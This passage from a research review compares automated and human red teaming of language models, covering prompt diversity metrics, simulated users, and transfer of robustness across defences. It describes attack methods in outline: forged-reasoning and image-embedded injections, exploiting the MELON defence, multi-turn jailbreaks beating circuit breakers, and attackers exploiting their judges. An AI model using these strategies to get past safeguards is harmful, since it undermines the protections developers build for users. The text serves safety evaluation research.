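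| Source of prompts | Number of prompts | Dangerous activities | Text formats | Regions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BAD (people) | 2,361 | 0.8 | 0.5 | 2.7 |
| Anthropic (people) | 38,961 | 3.2 | 0.6 | 1.6 |
| DeepMind's method, adapted (model) | 3,899 | 21.0 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| AART (model) | 3,269 | 38.4 | 14.8 | 41.0 |

This comparison strongly favours AART, because the keywords are the terms used to build its prompts. The adapted version of DeepMind's method comes closest to AART because the researchers instructed it to ask about dangerous or illegal activities. They did not instruct it to mention regions, and it mentioned none. The last column therefore reflects the instructions more than the abilities of language models or people. The table does support the narrower conclusion that a developer testing a writing assistant for users around the world could not rely on BAD or Anthropic's attacks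 alone.

Keyword matching also misses many relevant prompts. A prompt about Rome, for example, does not count as covering southern Europe unless it uses those words. When Radharapu and colleagues read 120 of AART's prompts, they found that 99.2% referred to the intended activity and 96.7% to the intended region. Reading the human collections the same way would presumably raise their figures too. Some matches also mean little, because the model's unedited list of dangerous crimes and activities included circuses, landfills and horse racing.

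### Languages and cultures

A prompt can name a place without showing any knowledge of it. One of AART's weaker prompts asked where to buy "sokehs" in Micronesia, but Sokehs is a district of the island of Pohnpei. The keyword count would still treat this prompt as covering Micronesia. The same caution applies to the place counts in Quaye and colleagues' image-generator study.

AART's demonstration was also entirely in English, so it tested regional subjects but not other languages. Wallace and colleagues report that GPT-Red's direct prompt injection exercises cover a broader mix of languages than earlier datasets. This should help GPT-Red find failures that English-speaking crowdworkers would miss, but training in more languages does not show how well it attacks in each one.

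*A Translational Note on AI Safety Evaluation* (2026) argues that comparisons between human and automated attackers tend to hide what benchmarks leave out. It accepts that automated attackers do better than people on existing benchmarks, but points out that every benchmark fixes in advance which harms, attacks and settings count. The people its designers had in mind may differ from those who will use the system. The paper calls this difference the "threat-model coverage gap", which searching harder within the benchmark does not close.

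The paper compares this with clinical medicine, where researchers excluded women from trials, and with pulse oximeters, which measure blood oxygen and can be less accurate on darker skin. In both cases, a larger study of the same kind of people would not have revealed the problem. The comparison makes a similar gap in red teaming plausible, but it does not show how large the gap is or whether crowdworkers would do better. A crowd recruited in one country could easily miss the same problems as the benchmark's designers.

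### New types of attack

Recent work on automated attackers is mostly about new ways of causing harms that developers already know about. Nasr and colleagues broke the 12 defences they studied by carefully adapting existing attack ideas to each one. Where a defence only changed the prompt, the same types of attack worked with and without it.

Their automated search could still find a strategy tailored to a particular defence. One defence, MELON, runs the assistant a second time with a different task and checks whether it tries to take the same actions. Without details of how MELON works, the search succeeded 76% of the time. When the researchers supplied full details, the search quickly found an approach that exploited the difference between the two runs, and its success rate rose to 95%. The search had not used this approach before, but a person with the same details might have thought of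 it too.

Wallace and colleagues at OpenAI make a stronger claim for GPT-Red, describing its forged-reasoning attack as "independently novel" at the time of discovery. Other researchers and contest participants also came up with forged reasoning, so the attack is good evidence that a model can invent a strategy on its own, but not that people would have missed it. GPT-Red also learned to place instructions inside realistic images. Anthropic's crowdworkers could not have found such attacks because they could only type.

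People still decided which harms GPT-Red would look for, because they set a goal for each exercise. GPT-Red could find an unexpected way to reach the goal, but it would get no reward for discovering that the assistant gave bad medical advice unless that was the goal.

### Lists and open exploration

A developer cannot work out what share of possible harms a set of attacks covers without knowing how many possible harms there are. Ganguli and colleagues call the space of possible harms "unknown and unbounded", so developers cannot tell how complete even a very large dataset is.

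Although the dataset is large, the absence of code attacks from it rules out little. If something never happens in n independent trials, we can be 95% confident that its true rate is below about 3/n. For 38,961 attacks, that would be about 1 in 13,000. But the attacks were not independent, since about 50 people wrote most of them. Counting the 324 workers instead gives a limit of about 0.9% of people. This limit also assumes that the workers were a random sample of the assistant's users.

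Reviewers can also miss rare attacks that are in the data. Anthropic's reviewers tagged only 1,000 conversations. A type of attack that made up 0.1% of the dataset, or about 39 conversations, would have had a 37% chance of not appearing in a random sample of that size.

A fixed list of harms makes coverage measurable. *AutoRedClaw* (2026), which describes an automated method for attacking AI agents, uses nine categories of risk and 12 strategies, giving 108 combinations. The first 500 successful attacks covered every category and strategy, with more than 95 combinations covered for one type of attack and more than 65 for another. Developers can look next at the combinations with no successes, but this measure would miss any risk outside the nine categories.

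A list also helps developers cover harms that people seldom choose to test. Child abuse and terrorism are among the most serious harms, but they were among the less common tags in Anthropic's data. A developer with a list can ask for 500 attacks about each.

Red teamers are freer to find unexpected harms when they aren't given a list. Ganguli and colleagues could have mentioned code in their instructions, but chose to be less prescriptive to encourage creativity. They say it is unclear how to strike the right balance, and suggest that combining the two approaches may be worthwhile.

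An attacker model can explore without a list too, but it usually needs a judge built to detect particular harms. DeepMind's classifier detected only offensive replies, but Perez and colleagues noticed more when they read them. Many were hostile to humanity, and in others the chatbot got around its own prompt in creative ways.

Researchers could combine the approaches by letting people explore first, adding categories for whatever ends up under "Other", and then having a model write attacks for the categories with the fewest. If people saw the list of categories at the start, many would probably work through it instead of looking for something new.

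## How repetitive and how natural the prompts are

A set of attacks can cover every category on a developer's list and still consist of a few prompts reworded hundreds of times. Such repetition wastes testing effort and adds little to adversarial training. Unnatural prompts can expose failures that no real user would trigger, which may not be worth fixing. Rewarding an attacker only for success can lead to both problems, because nothing discourages it from repeating itself or writing strange prompts.

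### Measuring repetition

Researchers usually measure repeated wording with Self-BLEU. It borrows BLEU, a score for machine translations based on how much wording they share with a human translation, and uses it to compare prompts from the same set. For a pair of prompts, p₁ is the share of the first prompt's words that also occur in the second, and p₂, p₃ and p₄ are the same shares for runs of two, three and four words. The score is

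BLEU = 100 × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4)

with a deduction if the first prompt is shorter than the second. Take three questions:

1. What would you do if you were invisible for a day?
2. What would you do if you were famous for a day?
3. Nobody can see you until midnight, so how do you spend your time?

Question 2 contains ten of the 11 words in question 1, eight of its ten two-word runs, six of its nine three-word runs and four of its eight four-word runs, which gives a score of 70. Question 3 shares no two-word run with either of the others, so it scores 0. Perez and colleagues scored each question against its closest match, so the three questions average 47. A higher score means more repetition.

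The example also shows that Self-BLEU doesn't measure whether questions mean the same thing. Questions 1 and 3 have the same meaning, and a chatbot that learned to handle one would probably handle the other, but they count as unrelated under Self-BLEU. Questions 1 and 2 count as close copies, although only one of them invites a reply about spying.

Other measures compare the prompts' meanings. A separate model turns each prompt into a vector, or list of numbers, so that prompts with similar meanings get similar vectors. The cosine similarity of two vectors is 1 if they point in the same direction and about 0 if they are unrelated. Researchers either average the similarity over all pairs of prompts or count the pairs above a cutoff as near-duplicates.

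The number of prompts that count as duplicates depends heavily on the similarity cutoff. *Intent Laundering* (2026) examined AdvBench, a widely used list of 520 harmful requests. At a cutoff of 0.95, more than 45% of the requests were near-identical to others. The researchers thought that 85% of a well-designed list should be unique, and AdvBench came close to that only at a cutoff of 0.99. They argue that each group of duplicates tests only one harmful intention, so a model's response to one request in the group is enough.

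Measures that compare prompts by meaning can also mislead. *Attacker Diversity Reduction in Adaptive LLM Red Teaming* (Tava, 2026) found that short prompts tended to be further apart in meaning than long ones even before training. An attacker that starts writing longer prompts can therefore seem to lose variety. Paraphrases of a single template can also fall below the similarity cutoff and count as different. These measures reflect a prompt's subject as well as its method, so an attacker that uses one trick on 50 subjects may look more varied than one that uses ten tricks on a single subject.

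### How DeepMind's attackers narrowed

Perez and colleagues reported several measures of variety for each of their attackers and for the crowdworkers' questions in BAD. Two of them are the share of three-word runs that are unique and the entropy of those runs, which is higher when the questions are spread more evenly over many different runs.

| Source of questions | Offensive replies | Self-BLEU | Unique three-word runs | Entropy |
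|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zero-shot | 3.7% | 42.3 | 70.5% | 9.20 |
| Few-shot | 7.7% | 44.3 | 66.8% | 9.08 |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 8.7% | 49.8 | 61.6% | 8.94 |
| Reinforcement learning, strong drift penalty | 13.9% | 51.8 | 60.5% | 8.92 |
| Reinforcement learning, medium drift penalty | 27.7% | 79.3 | 33.3% | 7.63 |
| Reinforcement learning, weak drift penalty | 42.3% | 84.4 | 23.3% | 6.81 |
| Smaller attacker, few-shot at the lowest T | 13.4% | 33.7 | 79.1% | 9.40 |
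| Crowdworkers (BAD) | 11.7% | 48.5 | 69.1% | 9.25 |

Weakening the drift penalty made the prompts more successful but less varied, with most of the loss in variety coming in the first step. Moving from the strong penalty to the medium one doubled the success rate and raised Self-BLEU by 27.5 points. The next step raised the success rate by almost 15 percentage points and Self-BLEU by only five points, since the prompts were already much less varied.

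With the weak penalty, 78% of the questions contained the word "invisible". Most presumably asked what the chatbot would do if nobody could see it. The attacker had seen this line of questioning before reinforcement learning began, because the researchers had first fine-tuned it on successful zero-shot questions, including one about becoming invisible. Reinforcement learning then made such questions much more frequent.

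In a set of 2,598 questions from the attacker with the highest success rate, about 570 would not mention invisibility. If those succeeded as often as the rest, they would produce roughly 240 offensive replies. The actual number would probably be lower, since the attacker came to repeat the invisibility question because it worked. The attacker with the strong penalty got about 360 offensive replies from a set of the same size, so the attacker with the highest success rate may have been worse at finding other questions that draw offensive replies.

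The smaller attacker's questions drew more offensive replies than the crowdworkers' did and were less repetitive by every measure in the table, so greater success does not always mean less variety. This attacker learned only from the examples in its prompt and could still write about other topics, though its questions became ruder.

How varied the crowdworkers' prompts seem depends on the measure. The crowdworkers repeated themselves more than the large zero-shot and few-shot attackers by Self-BLEU, but were more varied than any of the large attackers by entropy. Perez and colleagues write that the other measures gave similar results to Self-BLEU. This is true of how their large attackers rank against each other, but not of where the crowdworkers rank among them, so the experiment does not settle whether people repeat themselves more than zero-shot and few-shot attackers.

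### Templates written by crowdworkers

Some of Anthropic's crowdworkers, who were paid by the task, saved time by repeating themselves much more than these averages suggest. Ganguli and colleagues describe a template asking for an insulting term that starts with a given letter and refers to a given group. With 20 groups and 26 letters, a worker could write 520 attacks with almost no further thought. Two 12-word prompts that differ only in their last word have a BLEU score of 90, higher than the average for DeepMind's most repetitive attacker.

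The two kinds of repetition differ in cause and value. DeepMind's attacker got no reward for speed, so the question it repeated most at least pointed to a real weakness. Crowdworkers' pay did not depend on success, so they could keep using a template that the assistant always refused. Templates can help detect bias, as DeepMind's own test showed, but only if the tester changes nothing except the group, and these workers also changed the letter.

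The templates were common enough to show up in the data as a whole. In a memo about their study, Ganguli and colleagues map the attacks, and one labelled cluster consists of requests for offensive terms starting with a given letter. But they do not report how many attacks came from templates, and nobody appears to have published a count of near-duplicates in the 38,961 attacks. Ganguli and colleagues had the impression that their attacks were more varied than those in BAD, partly because there were more of them, but did not measure this.

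Because the data is public, anyone could measure the repetition by comparing every pair of attacks. There are about 759 million pairs, which a computer can handle. About 50 workers wrote most of the attacks, so the result would be most informative if it separated repetition within one worker's attacks from repetition between workers. A developer could reduce repetition within a worker's attacks by limiting how many each worker writes or by rejecting prompts too similar to that worker's earlier ones. Hiring more people would do little to reduce repetition between workers.

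In the closest published work, *Beyond the Safety Bundle*, Chehbouni, Colaço Carr and colleagues (2024) audited Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset, which includes comparisons of replies from similar red teaming by crowdworkers. They sorted the red-team prompts into ten topics, such as theft, drugs and racist language. These topics are too broad to show whether prompts share a template, but one of the ten consisted of irrelevant prompts, such as a question about alphabet soup and another about whether time flows only forward. Such prompts make a dataset more varied but no more useful, so a set with few duplicates may still contain few useful attacks.

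Ordinary users also send repetitive prompts. Arena's *Analysis of prompt freshness and benchmark contamination* covers 355,575 comparisons that visitors to its website made between two chatbots from May to December 2024. About 75% of each day's prompts differed substantially from every prompt on earlier days. The duplicates were largely greetings, stock test questions and prompts that one person had sent to several models on the same day. The 75% figure cannot be compared directly with Self-BLEU, but it suggests that a realistic set of prompts would contain some repetition, mostly of harmless prompts.

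### Variety in newer attackers

Since 2022, researchers have added rewards for novelty and other ways to keep attackers from repeating themselves. Training alone does not seem to prevent repetition. In an April 2026 NVIDIA study, Padmakumar and colleagues measured how much successful attacks on the same goal differed in meaning. The untrained model's attacks were slightly more varied on average than those of the best trained attackers. Among the trained attackers, however, the more successful ones also tended to be more varied.

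Much of the variety in that study probably came from the examples and disguises supplied in the attacker's prompts, which the attacker tended to use. When the researchers earlier trained an attacker on a single goal, with a detection program as the judge, its attacks were simpler and it exploited the judge more often.

The researchers rewarded attackers for variety by favouring attacks that differed from a reference set generated by the untrained model. This reward improved some attackers and made others collapse. One collapse came when the researchers added the reward to the settings that had worked best without it. They gave success and variety equal weight and had the resources for only one run of each configuration, so a different weighting might have avoided the collapse.

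Tava followed the loss of variety through training in a study published in November 2026. A 14-billion-parameter attacker and a smaller defender trained against each other for 12 rounds, with two updates to the attacker and one to the defender in each round. The attacker's reward depended only on success. After every update, it wrote eight attacks for each of 26 harmful requests from AdvBench, and Tava measured how far apart in meaning the attacks on each request were:

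diversity retained = average distance after training ÷ average distance before training

A result of 1 means that the attacker has kept all its original spread. The experiment had three runs, which ended as follows:

| | Run 1 | Run 2 | Run 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First attempts that succeeded, before and after | 4%, 73% | 0%, 58% | 0%, 81% |
| Diversity retained | 0.64 | 0.60 | 0.62 |
| Near-duplicates, before and after | 4.5%, 21.2% | 3.0%, 19.2% | 0%, 13.0% |
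| Successful attacks framed as hypothetical or fictional | 79% | 63% | 32% |
| Average length, compared with the start | 1.89 times | 1.16 times | 2.07 times |

In a second sample from the same attackers, the loss of diversity was 37% to 39%. Some of that loss may be due to the attacks being longer. When Tava compared only attacks of similar length, the loss was 28% to 32%, and the estimates were less certain.

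In two of the runs, diversity rose before it fell. It was 41% above its starting level after one update in the first run and 66% above after two updates in the second. A developer who checked only the early rounds could easily conclude that the attacker's prompts were not becoming repetitive.

Runs 1 and 3 retained almost the same amount of diversity by this measure, but their attacks used very different strategies. In Run 1, almost four fifths of the successful attacks presented the request as a story or thought experiment. In Run 3, a third did, and nearly as many built an innocent-looking scenario around the request. Others asked for the content in another format or tried to override the defender's instructions. An automatic comparison assigned these labels, and no person checked them. Even so, a developer choosing training data would probably prefer the attacks from Run 3 because their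 strategies are more varied, which the overall diversity score doesn't show.

Tava stopped training, partly to save money, after seeing that diversity had fallen clearly below the chosen threshold in all three runs. Stopping then may exaggerate the decline, because diversity went up and down from one update to the next. The experiment also did not include a fixed defender for comparison, so it does not show whether training the two models together slowed the loss of diversity or contributed to it.

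A different training method produced the opposite result. Ordinary reinforcement learning trains a model to produce the output with the highest reward. A generative flow network, or GFlowNet, learns to produce each output in proportion to its reward. If one prompt has a reward of 2 and another has a reward of 1, a model trained with ordinary reinforcement learning would eventually write only the first, but a GFlowNet would write the first twice as often as the second.

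Ozcam, Onen and colleagues (2026), in *Generating Attacks for LLMs with GFlowNets*, used this method to train a small attacker against Google's Gemma 3, then trained it further on its most successful attacks. The success rate rose from 8% to 79%, and the average similarity between attacks fell from 0.62 to 0.54. They did not try ordinary reinforcement learning on the same models, so it is unclear how much of the improvement came from the GFlowNet.

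The two results are compatible because the studies measured different things. Tava compared attacks on the same request, so only the approach could vary. Ozcam and colleagues compared all of their attacker's prompts with one another, including those on unrelated subjects. Their published examples are mostly plain requests for different harmful things. An attacker that learned to make more kinds of harmful requests without learning new ways to disguise them would do well on their measure and poorly on Tava's.

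Repetition may also make attacks less useful against other models. Ozcam and colleagues trained attackers in English and Turkish and found that the Turkish attacks were more alike than the English ones. When they replayed both sets against a larger version of Gemma, the Turkish attacks lost much of their success, while the English attacks kept most of theirs. The researchers attribute the drop to the Turkish attacks' lack of variety, though the larger model may also understand Turkish better.

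OpenAI trains GPT-Red against a varied group of defenders to keep it from settling on one kind of attack. Wallace and colleagues also tried training attackers against defenders that did not learn. Those attackers did well mainly against the defender they had trained on and were more likely to collapse into a few strategies. The evidence that GPT-Red avoids this is weaker than the evidence for its success rate, because the researchers judged its attacks to be very diverse by reading them and published no diversity score. Many of the attacks failed when replayed on other defenders, but that does not establish whether they are diverse, because an attacker that used a single trick on each defender would produce the same result.

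### Why the wording should be natural

Perez and colleagues insisted on fluent questions because they wanted to find failures that users might encounter. Automated methods that adjust a prompt piece by piece often produce nonsense, which can make a model fail but reveals little about which subjects or assumptions cause the failure. A fluent question with an unethical premise shows the developer what kind of example to add to the training data. The drift penalty helped keep the questions fluent as well as varied, because it kept the attacker close to a model that already wrote normal English.

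A nonsensical prompt can still be dangerous, because someone who finds one that works on the internet can paste it into a chatbot without understanding it. Developers should therefore test such prompts if they want to know what a determined attacker could do, but can leave them out if they want to know how often ordinary users will see a harmful reply.

A set of prompts can also be unnatural even if each prompt sounds normal. Anyone might ask a chatbot what it would do if it were invisible, but no group of users would ask about invisibility 78% of the time. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* (2026) compares large sets of conversations because reading them one at a time may not reveal patterns that distinguish simulated users from real ones.

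### Offensive questions and ordinary ones

The crowdworkers in BAD were more openly hostile than DeepMind's large attackers. From the published breakdown, it is possible to work out how often each kind of question drew an offensive reply:

| Source of questions | Questions that were offensive | Offensive replies to inoffensive questions | Offensive replies to offensive questions |
|---|---|---|---|
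| Zero-shot | 2.3% | 3.2% | about 26% |
| Few-shot | 7.1% | 5.6% | 35% |
| Reinforcement learning, strong drift penalty | 13.5% | 10.1% | 39% |
| Crowdworkers (BAD) | 35.6% | 4.8% | 24% |

Perez and colleagues say the figures behind the third row come from the attacker with the weak penalty, but the totals match only the attacker with the strong penalty.

The crowdworkers' inoffensive questions were only slightly better at drawing offensive replies than an attacker model's small talk. The trained attacker was about twice as good as the crowdworkers at finding inoffensive questions that drew offensive replies, though, unlike them, it had been trained using this chatbot's replies. The classifier's input included the question as well as the reply, so rude questions may have made some replies score as more offensive than they were.

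The zero-shot questions are therefore closest to ordinary users' questions in tone, but less close in subject, because the attacker was making small talk and people often ask an assistant for help with a task. Anthropic's Helpful and Harmless dataset gives some idea of the difference. Crowdworkers who asked the assistant for help discussed subjects such as cooking, history and holidays, while those who attacked it discussed subjects such as piracy, relationships and alcohol. Chehbouni and colleagues found that the two halves of the dataset shared only one topic, made up of words about the conversation itself.

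Because of this separation, a model trained on the data might learn to treat the name of a religious group as a sign of an attack. The words "Muslim" and "Jewish" appeared more often in the attacks than in the requests for help, while the reverse was true of "American" and "young". Chehbouni and colleagues trained three older models on the data and found that they could become overcautious to different degrees for different groups.

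The crowdworkers are a better match for people who abuse a chatbot for fun than for skilled adversaries. Someone who wants help with a crime has a reason to hide it, and the real users' jailbreaks collected for WildTeaming used far more tactics than the crowdworkers' attacks. Lists of harmful requests can be more obvious than either. *Intent Laundering* found that AdvBench overuses words that make the harmful intent explicit, and that this overuse accounts for much of the duplication in AdvBench. An assistant could do well on such a list by reacting to a few words. Trained attackers that can test their prompts, such as GPT-Red, are probably the closest to a persistent adversary, at least in how they search for weaknesses.

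### Simulated users over several turns

Over a whole conversation, an attacker model also has to react as a person would. Most of the evidence on this comes from models that play ordinary users, which developers use to test assistants cheaply. *Mind the Sim2Real Gap in User Simulation for Agentic Tasks* (2026) compared such models with real people in customer-service conversations. The simulated customers wrote too much and were uniformly polite. When GPT-4o played the customer, only 1% of its messages were short. A simulated customer might open with a full name, an email address, an order number and a date, while a real one would mention a return and a first name. Real customers were also more likely to make accusations and less likely to change their strategy. The researchers describe conversations with simulated customers as an "easy mode" for the assistant.

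An attacker model with the same habits could miss failures that occur when a user is angry or vague. Its prompts would also be easier for the assistant to recognise as a test. Instructions can correct some of this, since DeepMind could tell its attacker to be provocative. But a prompt that asks for anger may produce the same kind of anger every time, and correcting the average tone would not make the attacker's messages as varied as those of real people.

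Researchers have begun to measure that range. *Synthetic Users, Real Differences* compares about 1,000 real conversations from 16 kinds of chatbot application with simulated ones on eight features, including the user's intentions, emotions, knowledge of the subject, message length and mistakes. The simulated users failed to reproduce some behaviour specific to particular applications, so a simulator that is realistic in one application may be unrealistic in another. *Measuring and Mitigating the Distributional Gap Between Real and Simulated User Behaviors* (2026) groups users by what they do instead of how they write, then compares how common each kind of behaviour is among real and simulated users. This method would detect a simulator that imitates typing errors and slang perfectly but always simulates the same kind of person.

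The behaviour most relevant to red teaming is how a user responds to disagreement, because an attacker has to decide what to do when the assistant objects. Huang (2026), in *Do Simulated Users Push Back Like Real Users?*, took real conversations in which an assistant had either challenged or endorsed something the user said. Language models then wrote the user's next message, and Huang compared it with what the real user had written. The table shows how often the next message disputed the assistant's reply:

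| Situation | Real users | One GPT-based simulator |
|---|---|---|
| After a challenge | 20.5% | 27.1% |
| After an endorsement | 8.2% | 27.1% |
| After a challenge, assistant judged correct | 19% | 21% |
| After a challenge, assistant judged incorrect | 24% | 49% |
| After an endorsement, assistant judged correct | 7% | 16% |
| After an endorsement, assistant judged incorrect | 12% | 58% |

Real people mostly argued when the assistant disagreed with them, and whether the assistant was right made little difference. The simulator argued when the assistant was wrong, even if the assistant had just agreed with it. When challenged, the simulator also often claimed to have meant something slightly different. Huang judged that in about half of those messages it was still insisting on its original point. Counting that half as disputes narrowed the gap with real users but did not close it.

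Showing the simulator examples of real users' replies did not solve the problem. But another GPT-based simulator and two based on Claude reacted to challenges and endorsements much as real users did, so not all language-model simulators have this problem. Huang recommends testing each simulator separately.

The comparison covers only users who replied. Some people presumably give up when an assistant disagrees with them, so an attacker model that always continues would overstate how far ordinary conversations go. Continuing is realistic for a determined adversary. None of these studies compared attacker models with people trying to provoke an assistant, so nobody has measured whether a model that plays an ordinary user well can also play a hostile one. Researchers could test this with the thousands of real responses to refusals in BAD and Anthropic's attacks, although the people who wrote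 them were paid to continue.

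## Whether robustness learned from machine attacks holds against people

Developers want large numbers of machine-written attacks mainly for training, so they need to know whether an assistant that learns to resist those attacks also resists people. To find out, a developer can train a model on machine attacks and then have people attack both the trained model and the original. The relative fall in the people's success rate measures how much of the robustness transferred:

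relative fall = 1 − (success rate after training ÷ success rate before training)

If people succeeded in 40% of their attempts before training and 10% after it, the relative fall is 75%.

Tests should let people adapt their attacks to the trained model, because replayed attacks can understate what a live attacker would achieve. But most published tests replay old attacks.

Robustness can fail to transfer from machine attacks to human ones when the model learns too narrow a defence. Some automated methods produce strings of odd characters, and a model can learn to refuse whenever it sees one. This doesn't help against people, who don't write such strings. A model that learns to recognise a harmful request in any wording would also resist human attacks. Both models could score equally well against the attacks used in training, so only a test with other attackers would distinguish them.

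### Early tests on human attacks

Anthropic's 2022 work on Constitutional AI came close to testing this, though it was not designed to. A model had written most of the red-team prompts, and crowdworkers judged the resulting assistants less harmful than assistants trained on people's judgements of harm. But the method changed both the prompts and the source of the harm judgements, so the result does not show how much the machine-written prompts contributed.

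Sinha, Balashankar and colleagues (2023) ran a more direct experiment on classifiers, which only label text. In *Break it, Imitate it, Fix it*, they tested whether imitations of human attacks could prepare a classifier for later human attacks. One task was detecting hate speech. The other was natural language inference, in which the classifier reads two statements and decides whether the first supports the second, contradicts it or leaves it open. For both tasks, other researchers had collected several rounds of human attacks, retraining the target classifier between rounds.

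Sinha and colleagues trained a small language model on attacks from an early round, so that it could write more of the same kind. They called this direct imitation. In a second version, a simple classifier also nudged each word towards text with the intended label, and the output tended to recombine phrases from the human attacks. For comparison, they used two older programs, TextFooler and BERT-Attack, which replace individual words in existing attacks. They added each kind of generated attack to the human ones in the training data, then tested the classifier on human attacks:

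| Generated attacks added | Inference, round 1 | Inference, round 2 | Inference, round 3 | Hate speech, final round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 44.1% | 32.5% | 29.4% | 0.77 |
| TextFooler | 24.1% | 27.9% | 30.3% | 0.76 |
| BERT-Attack | 35.1% | 29.0% | 31.3% | 0.77 |
| Direct imitation | 48.2% | 39.1% | 40.2% | 0.76 |
| Imitation with nudging | 50.1% | 43.4% | 39.9% | 0.79 |

The inference columns give accuracy. The training attacks came from round 1. The last column gives AUC, the probability that the classifier scores a random hateful message above a random harmless one, which would be 0.5 for guessing.

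On the inference task, imitating human attacks clearly helped with later rounds, although 43.4% is still poor, since guessing among three labels would score about 33%. On hate speech, the gain from 0.77 to 0.79 is about the size of the standard error and could be chance. Sinha and colleagues conclude that attacks not modelled on people make a classifier less robust. Their results for the first two inference rounds support this, but such attacks slightly improved accuracy on the third and barely changed the hate-speech results.

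When the researchers trained the nudging version on ordinary examples instead of human attacks, the classifier's accuracy on the second inference round was 33.7%, almost ten points lower. The number of human attacks also mattered, since direct imitation raised accuracy on that round to 36.5% with 1,024 of them but gave no improvement with 200.

The attacks in the later rounds were a fixed set that people had written to defeat other models. Sinha and colleagues acknowledge that they did not collect new attacks to test whether people might adapt to the improved classifiers.

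### A model trained on optimised strings

Mazeika and colleagues ran a similar test with a chat model, R2D2, which they trained against GCG, the automated method that adjusts a prompt piece by piece. GCG is too slow to write new attacks from scratch at every training step, so the researchers kept a pool of 180 and gradually improved them. At each step, they took eight attacks from the pool, adjusted them five times against the current model, and trained the model to refuse them. Every 50 steps, they restarted a fifth of the pool to keep the attacks varied. They also trained the model on ordinary conversations to keep it useful.

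The natural comparison is Zephyr 7B, which developers built from the same base model without this training. The table shows how often attacks succeeded on the 400 text requests in *HarmBench*:

| Attack | Zephyr 7B | R2D2 | Relative fall |
|---|---|---|---|
| GCG | 69.5% | 5.5% | 92% |
| Saved human jailbreaks | 66.0% | 13.6% | 79% |
| Undisguised requests | about 66% | 14.2% | 78% |
| DeepMind's few-shot method | 62.0% | 43.5% | 30% |
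| PAIR | 58.8% | 48.0% | 18% |
| TAP, a relative of PAIR | 66.5% | 60.8% | 9% |

The fall in the success rate of human jailbreaks is weaker evidence of transfer than it appears, because on both models the jailbreaks worked about as often as direct requests. R2D2 had become much more likely to refuse obviously harmful requests, and these jailbreaks disguised the requests too little to show whether it would also refuse well-disguised ones.

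PAIR and TAP better indicate what a live attacker might do, because they write fluent prompts and revise them after seeing the target's reply. Training reduced their success only slightly. Mazeika and colleagues conclude that developers may need to train on several different kinds of attack.

R2D2's resistance also varied with the type of request. Undisguised requests succeeded 1% of the time when they stood alone, but 48% when they came with supporting text, such as a profile of the person to be deceived. Human jailbreaks succeeded 5.2% of the time with standalone requests and 36.2% with requests that had supporting text.

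### Experts in live conversations

In *LLM Defenses Are Not Robust to Multi-Turn Human Jailbreaks Yet*, Li, Han and colleagues (2024) at the data company Scale AI compared human attackers with six automated attacks on 240 requests from *HarmBench*. The people held live conversations with several defended versions of the same small Llama 3 model. Up to three people tried each request, for at most 30 minutes each, without seeing one another's work. A reply counted as harmful only if a human reviewer and GPT-4o both judged it harmful.

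| Defence | At least one automated attack succeeded | People succeeded |
|---|---|---|
| Circuit breakers, which disrupt the model's internal processing of harmful content | 8.3% | 51.7% |
| Latent adversarial training, which disturbs the model's internal state during training | 10.0% | 75.4% |
| DeRTa, which teaches the model to refuse even partway through a harmful reply | 68.3% | 87.9% |

These results show that a defence can hold against a set of automated attacks and still fail against people. They do not directly test whether robustness learned from machine attacks transfers to human ones, because Li and colleagues excluded defences trained against a particular attack. Latent adversarial training is the closest to such a defence, but it trains the model on changes to its internal state, not on machine-written prompts.

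The human attackers could also send several messages, while every automated attack had only one turn. About 92% of the successful human attacks took more than one. A model trained on single messages might do equally badly against an attacker model that could hold a conversation. The human attackers were experienced red teamers, most of whom had already tested at least three leading language models, so ordinary crowdworkers would probably have done less well. Li and colleagues warn against treating the gap as proof that people are better attackers, and estimate that human red teaming cost orders of magnitude more than automated attacks.

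The human red teamers also attacked Cygnet, a commercial model protected by circuit breakers. Its developers had reported that only one kind of automated attack, which tampers with the model's internals, succeeded against it. People succeeded on 70.4% of requests, more often than on the open model with circuit breakers, which automated attacks could sometimes beat. A developer who chose between the two models by automated score would therefore have picked the one that people found easier to break, although the automated results came from different researchers and may have used different settings.

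Nasr and colleagues broke 12 defences, including three trained on generated attacks: circuit breakers, StruQ and MetaSecAlign. Another, RPO, adds a protective instruction that a program has optimised against generated attacks. An attacker trained by reinforcement learning got past RPO 98% of the time.

That attacker was a machine, so the result does not directly show how well human attackers would do. It does suggest that the protective instruction worked mainly against the attacks used to write it. A defence that fails against a new automated attacker is probably not general enough to stop a capable person.

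### Filters trained on synthetic data

Anthropic has used people to test a different kind of defence: separate classifiers that screen an assistant's conversations for harmful content. *Constitutional Classifiers* describes how researchers trained them on synthetic data and built automated red-teaming systems, along with a library of jailbreak techniques that they could combine to disguise training examples. Outside attackers then tested the classifiers through HackerOne's bug-bounty platform, which pays people for finding flaws.

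An early version withstood thousands of hours of attempts to find a universal jailbreak, a single method that defeats the system on many different harmful requests. This is better evidence than a replay because the attackers could respond to the defence. But they could get an occasional harmful answer without finding a universal jailbreak. The synthetic data also drew on techniques that people had put in the library, so the result is not a pure test of robustness learned from machine attacks. Anthropic used human red teamers and HackerOne again to test the successor described in *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), which is meant to be efficient enough for everyday use.

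### How IH-Challenge trains a model

*IH-Challenge*, which OpenAI published in March 2026, comes closest to testing whether robustness learned from machine attacks holds against people. Guo and colleagues used an attacker model to train a version of GPT-5 Mini, then paid 127 people to attack the trained model live.

The training concerns the instruction hierarchy, the rule for deciding whose instructions an assistant follows when they conflict. System messages from the company that provides the model come first, then those from the developer of an application, then the user's, and finally text returned by tools such as a search engine. Guo and colleagues define the rule by narrowing down the acceptable replies. Let B be the set of replies that the higher-ranking instructions allow, and C the set that the next instruction allows. The new set is

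B ∩ C if at least one reply satisfies both, and otherwise B

If the system message forbids revealing a PIN and the user asks for a reply in French, the assistant can follow both instructions by answering in French without the PIN. If the user asks for the PIN, no reply can follow both, so the assistant ignores the user's request.

The dataset has four kinds of task:

- **Single rules**, such as never using a certain word or always including one.
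- **Several rules at once**, between two and six, where breaking any of them counts as a failure.
- **Rules for handling a message**, such as finding the last city it names and giving the answer in a fixed format.
- **Harmless requests that look forbidden**, where refusing counts as a failure.

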